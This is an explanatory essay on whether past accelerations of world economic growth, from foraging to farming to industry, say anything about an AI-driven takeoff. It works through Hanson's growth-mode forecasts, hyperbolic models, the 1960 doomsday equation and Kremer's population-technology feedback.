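# Past accelerations of economic growth as evidence about AI takeoff

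## Growth rates, doubling times and the question about AI

On the usual account, forager populations grew too slowly for anyone to notice, farming populations grew faster but still by less than 0.1% a year, and since the nineteenth century world output has come to double within a few decades. Historians link the first acceleration to the spread of agriculture, which began about 10,000 years ago, and the second to the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Since the late 1990s, a small group of economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers has asked whether these two accelerations are evidence about a third, with AI as the most likely cause.

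### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) estimates that GWP was $74 trillion in 2019 in 1990 dollars, twice the 2000 figure.

The growth rate is the percentage by which GWP rises in a year. Very small percentages are hard to picture, so writers on long-run growth often give the doubling time instead: how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. If a quantity grows continuously at a rate g, then after t years it is e^(gt) times as large as at the start. It has doubled when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2, so

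doubling time = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g,

with g as a fraction (3% is 0.03). Four rates matter most in the debate about AI:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003% | about 231,000 years | a common estimate for foragers |
| 0.08% | about 870 years | a common estimate for farming societies |
| 3% | about 23 years | roughly the world economy today |
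| 30% | about 2.3 years | a common threshold for "explosive" growth |

The formula treats growth as continuous. If 30% growth is compounded once a year instead, doubling takes 2.6 years; at the lower rates, this hardly changes the doubling time. At 0.08% a year, the world economy would grow by about 5% over a sixty-year lifetime. At 3%, it would grow to almost six times its original size.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes the most widely used forecasts of world growth. Its World Economic Outlook of 13 October 2026 puts growth at 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). At 3.1% a year, the world economy doubles in about 22 years. The 2026 forecast is slightly below the "around 3.3% in recent years" that Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist,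 cited in April at the release of the IMF's *3Q World Economic Outlook* (2026). AI already affects these figures, mostly because building data centres and chips adds to demand. KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%* (2026) reported that Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, named investment in AI infrastructure as a key reason why growth has stayed near 3% despite a war-driven energy shock. This investment has so far offset other losses without lifting world growth above its recent average.

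The world economy grows as population rises, poorer countries catch up by adopting methods that richer ones already use, and the richest countries become more productive. Frontier growth is the growth of income per person in the most productive countries, which have no richer countries to copy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), another study for Open Philanthropy, uses the United States to represent the frontier. Income per person there has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, doubling roughly every 35 years, with the Great Depression as the only large interruption. The long record shows acceleration while the best recent data show a steady rate, and much of the disagreement about AI is over which of the two to extend.

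### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and therefore a constant doubling time. It can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means very fast. An economy that grew by 0.0003% a year for two million years would be growing exponentially. In superexponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises over time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

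Hyperbolic growth is a particular kind of superexponential growth, in which the rate rises as a power of the level:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Here Y is output, s is a constant, and B is the scale exponent, which measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the size of the economy doubles its growth rate.

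Whenever B is above 0, the formula gives infinite output at a finite date. If B is 1 and the next doubling takes 100 years, the economy will then be growing twice as fast, so the following doubling will take 50 years, the one after that 25, and so on. Infinitely many such doublings take only 200 years in total. More generally, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, so a growth rate of 1% and a B of 0.5 also give 200 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* analyzes estimates of world output by the economic historian Bradford DeLong, which imply a B between 0.5 and 0.75. It also notes that growth fell well behind this trend during the twentieth century.

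Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the formula becomes inaccurate at some point, perhaps because new ideas take time to spread or natural resources run short. Nobody in the debate expects output to become infinite, so the practical question is how high growth would rise before such limits held it back.

Long-run growth can also accelerate in steps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes history as a short series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant percentage rate until a faster mode replaces it. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, each mode is a straight line steeper than the one before, with bends between them, while hyperbolic growth is a single curve that steepens throughout. The two can look much alike when data points are few and uncertain. But a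 century of steady growth counts against a hyperbolic model, whereas it is normal within a growth mode and tells us little about when that mode will end.

### Three periods, with disputed edges

Most accounts divide the human past into three periods. Foraging lasted from the earliest humans, some two million years ago, until about 10,000 years ago. Farming then supported most of the world's people until industry began to change growth, between about 1750 and 1900 depending on the measure. Hanson's fitted doubling times are about 230,000 years for foragers, 900 for farmers and 15 for industry. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, lays the last million years along an American football field. Agriculture arrives with one yard to go, the Roman Empire is at its height seven inches from the goal line, and the Industrial Revolution starts in the final inch.

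The foraging figure shows how limited the evidence can be. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular account of his argument published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson starts with about 10,000 early humans two million years ago and ends with about 4 million people on the eve of farming. This 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings over two million years, or one about every 230,000 years. Because this is an average between two endpoints, it is compatible with smooth growth, and also with long stagnation, sudden expansions and collapses.

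According to Davidson, growth in the GWP series that Roodman uses first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, which correspond to doubling times of about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. If the series is right, growth rose tenfold before industry existed, and a single doubling time of 900 years for the farming era hides most of what happened. But the early figures are partly guesswork, and a jump between two of them may only reflect how somebody estimated an ancient population. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is therefore cautious in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. He treats it as undisputed that the industrial period is far shorter and far faster than what came before, but says only that growth under farming was "probably faster" than among foragers, and perhaps chaotic.

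### Why population can stand in for output before 1800

No one kept national accounts in the Bronze Age, so estimates of early GWP rely on the assumption that the world economy was then Malthusian, meaning that extra output led to more people and income per person stayed near subsistence.

When somebody finds a better way to grow wheat, food per head rises for a time. Fewer children die, or couples have more children, and the population grows. Because the amount of land is fixed, each additional worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Food per head falls until the population stops growing, and there are then more people, about as poor as before.

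Jones gives this a compact form. Leaving aside random shocks, he writes output as

Y = A^σ × L^β × T^(1−β)

where A is the stock of ideas, L is labour, T is land, σ is positive and β lies between 0 and 1. If land is fixed and equal to 1, output per worker is A^σ / L^(1−β), which falls as the number of workers rises. Now hold output per worker at a subsistence level c and solve for the number of workers:

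L = (A^σ / c)^(1/(1−β))

Population then depends only on ideas and the subsistence level. If β is one half, discoveries that double A^σ eventually quadruple the population and leave income per person unchanged. Population estimates therefore give historians a rough measure of both technology and total output.

Roodman's series starts this way. Its figure for 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, the income that the economic historian Angus Maddison took as subsistence. Roodman writes that most people lived barely above that level until about 1800, so the history of GWP was mostly the history of population. The early output figures are therefore largely population estimates converted into dollars, and they cannot show people becoming richer without becoming more numerous.

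The most common explanation of why growth sped up is also based on the Malthusian economy. In the population-technology feedback, more people produce more ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. Using an idea does not use it up, so a discovery can benefit a large population as easily as a small one, and a large population has more people who might make discoveries. Growth accelerates if this effect is strong enough to outweigh the shortage of land.

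In the richer countries, the demographic transition (the fall in death rates and then in birth rates as societies grow richer) then broke the loop. Davidson dates the break to around 1880. After it, extra output raised incomes but no longer produced a matching number of people. By Roodman's figures, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, while GWP kept growing at a few percent a year. Population is therefore a poor substitute for output in the modern period.

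### What the past might show about AI

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI that transforms the economy or far surpasses people. Writers disagree about how long it would take and whether it would happen at all. The economic outcome they discuss most is explosive growth, in which world output grows about ten times faster than it does today, often defined as 30% a year or more. An economy growing at 3% a year is about a third larger after ten years, while one growing at 30% is almost fourteen times as large.

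AI stands out because most inventions improve only part of the economy. Hanson points out that farming, mining, energy and transport each make up a small share of output in rich countries, so even a spectacular advance in one of them would raise total output only a little. Wages make up about two thirds of income in these countries, so machines that could do most human work would affect nearly the whole economy. Factories could also build more of these machines much faster than families can raise and educate workers. Davidson suggests that the old feedback might then resume, with AI systems taking the place of additional people.

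Whether history supports that expectation depends on how one forecasts from it. A family planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by listing the jobs and adding up the days. This is an inside view, which reasons from the causes of the case itself. The family can instead ask how long its neighbours' kitchens took. This is an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one.

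Great accelerations of growth are rare and differ from one another, so the choice of reference class can decide the answer. A large jump in growth looks normal if AI is grouped with farming and industry, but unlikely if it is grouped with electricity, the car and the computer, since frontier growth stayed near 2% a year through all of them. Hanson himself observes that no single technology visibly affected world growth between 1950 and 2003. An outside view therefore needs some argument, based on the details of AI itself, about which past inventions it resembles.

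Two past accelerations of growth may be evidence that a third, driven by AI, is more likely, and may also help predict how fast it would be. A reader might accept that growth rates can jump and still doubt that two earlier jumps predict the size of another. Growth of 30% a year would double the economy in about 2.6 years, while Hanson's extrapolation from earlier growth modes gives a doubling time of weeks.

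There are four main views in this debate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, holds that history is a sequence of exponential growth modes and that a further jump, most plausibly through machine intelligence, would fit the pattern. David Roodman models the record since 10,000 BCE as a single continuous but erratic acceleration, in which a larger economy tends to grow faster, and takes it as a sign that another economic explosion is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated Hanson in 2008, argues that farming, industry and AI have too few causes in common to form a usable reference class, though he expects AI to advance very quickly for other reasons. Most academic forecasters of long-run growth hold what Davidson calls the "standard story", that the steady frontier growth of the past 150 years is the better guide to the rest of this century.

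## The view that history is a sequence of exponential growth modes

Of the four views, Robin Hanson's leads to the most precise and surprising forecast, a world economy that doubles within weeks. He first announced a vaguer version in an email, *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), where he wrote that the economy might move to a faster growth mode within about fifty years and then take between one month and four years to double. He revised the paper behind this email, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, several times up to December 2000. The figures below come from the web version of 3 May 2000 unless otherwise stated.

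### Why growth would come in modes

Some part of the economy is always growing much faster than the whole. A young industry may double every few years, but it depends on the rest of the economy for workers, materials and customers, so it nearly always slows down as it grows large. Hanson argues that, very rarely, a fast-growing process changes the rest of the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match, as happened with farming and industry. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that most innovations, including fire, writing, computers and plastics, happen within a growth mode and don't change its growth rate.

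Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not begin earlier is that a new growth mode needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, each economy has some chance of finding the next mode by accident, and a larger economy has more chances. Either way, transitions would come at roughly predictable scales.

If a new growth mode exists on a small scale before it takes over, something should have been growing at an industrial pace before the economy did. Hanson proposes that this was science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. He suggests, though "only weakly", that industry differs from farming in that its knowledge spreads through networks of specialists who publish for one another.

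Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, offers a different reason for two speeds of growth, based on the supply of capital. In the familiar slow mode, people's impatience limits rates of return, because they want a reward for waiting. In the fast mode, only the world's wealth limits investment. But he did not think theory had yet explained the historical pattern. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, called the pattern the strongest case he had heard for something like a "singularity", but added that it left a lot of uncertainty and that a theoretical model of the next change would make him much more confident.

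### Adding the modes together

Hanson fits his models to 54 estimates of world product, most of them DeLong's. The simplest model is a sum of exponentials:

Y = A₁ × e^(g₁t) + A₂ × e^(g₂t) + …

Each term is a mode with a starting size A and a growth rate g. Suppose an old economy of size 1,000,000 doubles every 1,000 years, and a new one of size 1 doubles every 10 years. After a century the new economy has reached 1,024, about a tenth of 1% of total output, which is too little to notice. After two centuries the two are about equal. Thirty years later the new one is seven times as large as the old. Total growth has jumped from one steady rate to another, although each economy grew at a constant rate throughout.

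A sum of four exponential terms fits Hanson's data much better than the best hyperbola does, with an average error of 1.8%. The terms double every 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year term is the largest from 1730 to 1903 but has no obvious counterpart in history. Hanson concludes that it appears only because a plain sum switches between modes too abruptly to match the slow start of industry.

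He therefore replaces the sum with a formula that economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode, y is the new one, and the power a determines how suddenly one gives way to the other. If a is 1, the formula is the plain sum again. If a is very large, C is simply whichever of x and y is larger, and the switch is instant. For values in between, it helps to look at growth rates. Differentiating the formula shows that C grows at a weighted average of the two modes' rates:

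growth of C = (1 − w) × growth of x + w × growth of y, where w = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

When the new mode is one tenth the size of the old, its growth rate has a weight of 0.4% in the overall growth rate if the power is 2.4, 9% if the power is 1, and 45% if the power is 0.094. With a high power, the new mode therefore barely affects overall growth until it is nearly as large as the old one, and then growth shifts quickly to the new rate. With a low power, the new mode raises growth from early on, but the old mode also keeps slowing growth long after the new one has overtaken it.

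Three exponentials combined in this way fit slightly better than the sum of four, with the same number of free parameters and a total squared error 8.5% smaller. Hanson prefers this version:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode, in doublings | Growth in world product due to the mode, in doublings | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 | – |
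| Hunters | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Farmers | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

A speed-up of 7.3 doublings means that growth became about 158 times faster (2^7.3). The first row describes the brains of the largest animals, which Hanson adds as a possible earlier mode. He attributes the high power for farming to competition, since farmers and hunters needed the same land and labour. Industry and farming instead helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and industrial technology often improved farming.

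### How fast the next mode would be

The forecast assumes that each new speed-up is a fresh draw from the same distribution as the old ones. The past speed-ups are then a sample of what to expect. Hanson takes the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, about 329 weeks, and divides it by each of them:

- by 2^7.3, about 158, which gives 2.1 weeks;
- by 2^7.9, about 239, which gives 1.4 weeks;
- by 2^7.2, about 147, which gives 2.2 weeks.

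His own results, from unrounded figures, are 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The sum of exponentials gives a less precise forecast. In that model, the growth rate doubled 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 times in the past speed-ups. If the next speed-up matched one of these, the economy's doubling time would fall from the industrial mode's 15 years to about five weeks, three weeks, one year or four years, respectively. Most of the precision of the CES forecast therefore comes from the choice of formula, even though the two models fit the data almost equally well.

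Hanson's wording changed over time. The May version concludes that the world "will likely see" a very dramatic change within a century, while the later text that Cold Takes quotes has "could see", with a doubling time of two weeks or less. In the December 2000 abstract, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. Econlib (2004) quotes him giving a range of seven to sixteen days. The opening of the IEEE Spectrum article has him "expect" a discontinuity, but he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that this was a bit too bold and that his draft had only "may".

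### When it would arrive

To estimate when the next mode will begin, Hanson assumes that each mode lasts through a similar amount of growth. In the CES table, hunting multiplied world product by 2^8.9 and farming by 2^7.6, each compared with what the earlier modes alone would have produced. Industry had already passed 2^9.2 by 2000. If industry were to end after as much growth as farming, the next mode should have arrived in 1976, or in 1996 if it were to end after as much as hunting. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the brain-size mode did, the next mode would arrive in 2072.

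He also tries counting a mode's doublings only from the date when it begins to dominate. Farming dominated for 6,876 years, or 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. Starting from 2020, industry would complete as many doublings in about 48 years, and Hanson's date is 2067. Using the hunters' 8.9 doublings instead gives 2075, and using the 16 doublings of brain size gives 2120. With the sum of exponentials, the sample dates run from 1963 to 2162.

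These dates are much weaker evidence than the speeds. Two reasonable ways of counting the same doublings give forecasts that differ by up to ninety years, and several of the dates have passed without a new mode. Hanson also considers his timing estimates less reliable than his growth rates. In IEEE Spectrum he counts nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and says the world is "already overdue" for a transition if such numbers repeat.

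### How long the change would take

Hanson observes in the same article that each transition took much less time than the previous mode took to double. Farming needed a few millennia to take over and industry a few centuries. The CES formula shows where such figures come from. The weight w rises along an S-shaped curve, and the time it needs to go from 10% to 90% is

ln 81 / (a × difference between the two growth rates), or about 4.4 / (a × difference)

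By this measure, the values in the table give transition times of about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry (author's arithmetic, not Hanson's). The farming transition lasted about 1% of a forager doubling time, but the industrial one lasts almost half of a farming doubling time, so "much less" describes it poorly.

If the next mode doubles every 2.3 weeks and has industry's low power, the same formula gives a transition of about three years. With farming's high power, the transition would take about six weeks. Both times are short because a mode that doubles every few weeks quickly outgrows everything else, even if the modes mix gradually.

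Hanson's paper includes a scenario of this kind, with 2041 as an illustrative start date. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041, which is still too little to stand out from an ordinary good year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. In the IEEE Spectrum version, growth first departs noticeably from trend, and three years later output is doubling within a year. Output then grows perhaps a million-fold in two more years. Anyone who waited for growth statistics to confirm the change would have very little time to respond.

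### How regular the pattern is

Three speed-ups of 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2 doublings look very alike. But three numbers can resemble one another by luck, and a prediction interval makes allowance for this. It gives the range in which the next value should fall with a certain probability, if all the values come independently from one normal distribution. For n past values with mean m and standard deviation s, the interval is

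m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is large when n is small. For the three CES speed-ups, m is 7.47, s is 0.38 and t is 4.30 for a 95% interval. The next speed-up should then lie between 5.6 and 9.3 doublings, or between about 50 and 650 times. From a base of 6.3 years, the new doubling time would be somewhere between three and a half days and seven weeks.

The result depends heavily on which speed-ups go into it (all author's arithmetic):

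| Speed-ups used, in doublings | 95% interval for the next change in growth |
|---|---|
| CES, May 2000: 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 | about 50 to 650 times faster |
| The same without brain size: 7.9, 7.2 | from slightly slower to 39,000 times faster |
| Sum of exponentials: 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 | from 32 times slower to 48,000 times faster |
| CES, March 2000 draft: 3.4, 7.2, 7.2 | from 31 times slower to 117,000 times faster |

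Only the first row rules out a slowdown, and that result depends on both the CES formula and the brain-size mode. With the sum of exponentials, the history of growth is compatible with almost any change.

The last row comes from a draft that Hanson circulated by email on 22 March 2000 (Hanson 2000, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*). The draft claimed only that the last two modes had each grown over a hundred times faster than the one before. Hal Finney, a software developer, quoted its tables in his reply (Finney 2000, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*). They list two prehistoric modes, with doubling times of 1.4 million and 130,000 years. The second grew about ten times as fast as the first, a speed-up of 3.4 doublings.

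Three weeks later, in another message with the same title, Hanson (2000) announced revised prehistoric data. The extra mode had disappeared, and with brain size as the earlier mode, every step was now more than a hundredfold. He had good reason to revise the data, since the old figures were forty-year-old speculations from a single source and the new ones drew on genetic evidence. But because this regularity appeared when he replaced a handful of prehistoric estimates, it could disappear with the next revision.

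Hanson defends relying on a small sample by arguing that past transitions are among the few concrete guides available. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue, but also foolish to ignore the patterns we see. Karnofsky similarly writes in Cold Takes that he sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but he accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. These arguments are a fair defence of taking a large speed-up seriously, but they give much weaker support to a forecast of two weeks, which requires the speed-ups to resemble one another closely.

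### Brain size as a growth mode

The brain-size mode has a large effect on the forecast because without it the CES model has only two speed-ups. The doubling time for brain size combines two trends over the 550 million years since large animals appeared in the fossil record. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and the ratio of brain volume to the 2/3 power of body volume doubled about every 50 million. Together, these trends mean that the largest brains doubled in size every 34 million years.

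Hanson concedes that brain size "does not translate very directly into world product". He includes it because an economy of human-like creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain, so brain growth seems to be the process that mattered before people spread. But the largest brains did not belong to our ancestors in particular, and nobody has shown that brain growth and economic growth should accelerate by similar factors. In IEEE Spectrum, he calls both this mode and a possible earlier one, based on the growth of the universe, "very speculative".

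### A doubling time of 6.3 years that nobody has observed

Finney also doubted that industry could sustain a doubling time of 6.3 years, when the American stock market had taken about 15 to 20 years to double for most of the twentieth century. He found it equally odd that industry would begin to dominate only around 2020. If the old mode was farming, this would mean that the world's agricultural output was still larger than its industrial output, which he doubted.

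Hanson (2000) replied under the same title that the world was still in the middle of the transition, when the growth rate is only half its final value. A doubling time of 15 years over the previous half century was therefore consistent with a final doubling time of 6.3 years. His arithmetic is right, because the weight w is one half when x and y are equal. Farming's growth rate is close to zero, so the total then grows at about half the industrial rate. He promised to look into the question about agriculture, and in the May version he accepts that a literal reading of the two modes does not work, since much of the economy outside farming has to count as "old".

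The formula explains part of the puzzle. With a power as low as 0.094, the two modes nearly multiply each other, so neither is a measurable share of output. When x and y are equal, total output is about 1,600 times as large as either (author's arithmetic). Industry can therefore have raised output several hundredfold by 2000 and still not "dominate" until 2020. This removes the apparent contradiction with agricultural statistics, but it also means that 2020 does not correspond to any observable event.

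Growth since 2000 is a better test, because growth should have kept speeding up if the transition is still in progress. The fitted CES model gives an average doubling time of about 16 years for 1950 to 2000, as Hanson claimed. For 2000 to 2019 it gives 13 years, which implies that output should have grown 2.7-fold (author's arithmetic). Roodman estimates that output only doubled. Part of the gap may come from DeLong's data, which, as Finney noticed, include an extra factor of four for better products since 1800. If that factor is spread evenly over two centuries, actual growth rises to about 2.3-fold, still well short of 2.7. The 15-year mode in the sum of exponentials predicts 2.4-fold growth, which is closer.

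The forecast doubling time is longer if the current doubling time is longer. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson combines a current doubling time of 15 years with speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to get a new doubling time of "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives 3 to 13 weeks; a week to a month roughly fits the 6.3-year figure. Starting from today's doubling time of about 22 years, and recalculating industry's speed-up over farming to match, gives 5 to 28 weeks (author's arithmetic). The objection is serious for anyone who cares about the difference between days and months. But even at the slow end, the economy would grow more than threefold in a year, far above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

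### Hanson's tests of the model

Hanson checked how well his models would have predicted twentieth-century growth with data only up to 1900. The sum of exponentials would have predicted that world product would grow by a factor of 35, and it grew by a factor of 37. The CES model would have predicted a factor of only 22, mainly because it would have placed the transition to industry in about 2060. Its estimate of the final industrial doubling time was much closer, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3.

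These are good results for a century that contained two world wars and the Great Depression. But the industrial speed-up was already in the data by 1900, so the test shows that the models can extend a mode that has begun, while the AI forecast requires predicting a mode before it begins. A fairer test would use only the modes before industry. From the first two speed-ups in the CES table, a forecaster would have expected output in the next mode to double every four to six years. That is reasonably close to the fitted 6.3 years but several times faster than any growth the world has since recorded. A forecaster who assumed that farming would dominate for as many doublings as hunting did would have expected industry to take over around AD 3200, more than a thousand years after Hanson's date of 2020 (author's arithmetic).

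Hanson returned to the subject with archaeological evidence in a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*. Many archaeologists had believed that modern human behaviour appeared quite suddenly about 50,000 years ago, in a "creative explosion". Such an important revolution in the middle of the foraging era would not fit a single forager mode. Hanson's model implied instead that growth sped up smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly its full pace about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900 for industry.

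He found support in reports from a scientific meeting. A study of stone tools from South Africa concluded that hunters had made stone-pointed spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought. Excavators in Jordan had uncovered a 20,000-year-old settlement full of objects typical of much later sites, which suggested that farming villages had much earlier origins. Many archaeologists had come to think that apparent revolutions reflect gaps in the archaeological record, or changes in behaviour as conditions changed.

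The evidence counts against a sudden break 50,000 years ago, but it concerns tools and settlements, whereas the model describes the growth of output. It also supports a different version of the model over the one Hanson fitted in 2000. The post assumes that the transitions to farming and to industry were about equally smooth, but Hanson's CES fit made the farming transition far sharper. With that fit's power of 2.4 for farming, growth would not have risen a tenth above the forager rate until about 9000 BC. With industry's power of 0.094, the farming transition would have taken some 60,000 years, which is much closer to what the post describes (author's arithmetic).

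One commenter on the Overcoming Bias post wished that Hanson would declare his tests before seeing the data. Another replied that the case for a creative explosion rested on cave paintings, sculptures and ritual burials, so older spear points do not weaken it. A third complained that a change "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, since most people who had read it would be dead by 2130. The post is more specific about the transition itself, which should take no more than five years and leave output doubling every month or faster. An acceleration that took several decades to reach that speed, or that levelled off at a doubling time of several years, would contradict the model regardless of when it happened.

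## The view that growth has accelerated continuously

A single process could also have produced the history that Hanson describes with several growth modes. On this view, the growth rate has always depended on the size of the human population or economy. A larger world grew faster, which made it larger still, so growth could accelerate without farming and industry each introducing a new growth rate. Three electrical engineers gave the idea its best-known form in 1960, using population instead of output, and economists later explained why it might be true.

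### The "doomsday" equation

Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they become crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food and space until their numbers level off. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, that people are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions. A large enough coalition behaves like a single player in a game against nature. More people may then make survival easier, so that the population grows faster as it gets larger.

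They therefore made the growth rate of population, N, proportional to a power of N. This is the hyperbolic formula with N in place of output, and its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k, where k = 1/B

Population becomes infinite at the date t₀, which they called "doomsday". They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1960, and found

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years;
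- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹;
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009.

The scale exponent B is therefore almost exactly 1, so a population twice as large grew twice as fast. Each doubling takes about half the time left before t₀. (The paper has 0.445 instead of 0.50, an arithmetic error that does not affect the fit.) The decimal .87 falls in mid-November. Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

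The curve typically missed the estimates by only about 7%, but this depends partly on which estimates were available in 1960. Compared with the later estimates in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the formula stays within about 11% from 1650 to 1950, but for the year 1 it gives 95 million people where Kremer has 170 million (author's arithmetic). It also fails for the distant past. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that it would place the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They expected such inconsistencies because the formula assumes that people can communicate with one another.

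They also claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The shrinking error is less impressive than it sounds, because doomsday was also getting closer. The error was about a quarter of the remaining time for Charlemagne and Elizabeth, and about a seventh for Napoleon (author's arithmetic).

The paper's serious purpose was to persuade society to bring the average family down to just over two children. Von Foerster and his coauthors thought people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology would keep food supplies growing. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population.

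### The formula after 1960

The date passed on 13 November 2026, and UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reported the obvious result. The formula's values for earlier years show when it went wrong (author's arithmetic, for the start of each year except 2026):

| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
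| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | about 6 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 8 billion |
| July 2026 | about 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

The actual figures for 1960 and 1990 come from Kremer. For 2000, the table uses the 6 billion that DeLong (1998) gives for his own time, and for 2020 it uses Yakovenko's 2023 figure of 8.06 billion, rounded down. The last figure is a United Nations estimate in Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

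For about three decades, the formula's population figures were slightly too low. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway to doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom UA.News cites, says population fell below it around 1993. The two accounts nearly agree, since the formula and the actual population crossed at about that time. MacEachern adds that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts.

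The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction much earlier. According to the formula, population should have grown by 1.5% a year in 1960, 1.7% in 1970 and 2.1% in 1980 (author's arithmetic). Kremer gives actual growth of 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8% a year in the decades that began in those years. Growth was therefore too slow by 1980, but fast growth after the Second World War had raised population above the curve, and it stayed above for more than a decade afterwards. The size of a population or an economy can stay close to a hyperbola well after the acceleration has ended, so growth rates are the better test. Falling birth rates are the main reason growth slowed. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts today's global birth rate at slightly less than half that of 1960.

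Newer estimates also cast doubt on the idea that population followed a single curve before 1960. Yakovenko finds that a simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2030, fits well only from about 1700 to 2000. Growth was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BC and then sped up gradually, on a path that would have reached infinity in 3130. Around 1693, the number of people added each year began to follow a curve about four times as steep. He attributes this to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. He describes both periods with the same kind of equation but has to change its constants, which is hard to reconcile with a single unchanging process.

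### Why growth would depend on population

Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that larger populations grow faster. Kremer derived this from the population-technology feedback, building on an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee. The simplest version of Kremer's model has three steps.

**Population.** The starting point is the Malthusian model above, with land fixed and σ equal to 1. Output is Y = A × L^β, and income stays at the subsistence level c, so

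L = (A / c)^(1/(1−β))

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time turns this into a relation between growth rates:

growth of L = growth of A / (1 − β)

If β is two thirds, technology that improves by 0.1% a year supports population growth of 0.3% a year.

**Ideas.** Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

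growth of A = g × L

where g is research productivity per person.

**The loop.** Combining the last two equations gives

growth of L = (g / (1 − β)) × L

This model is the hyperbolic formula with a scale exponent of 1. The population's growth rate is proportional to its size, as in the doomsday equation, although individual people don't become more inventive.

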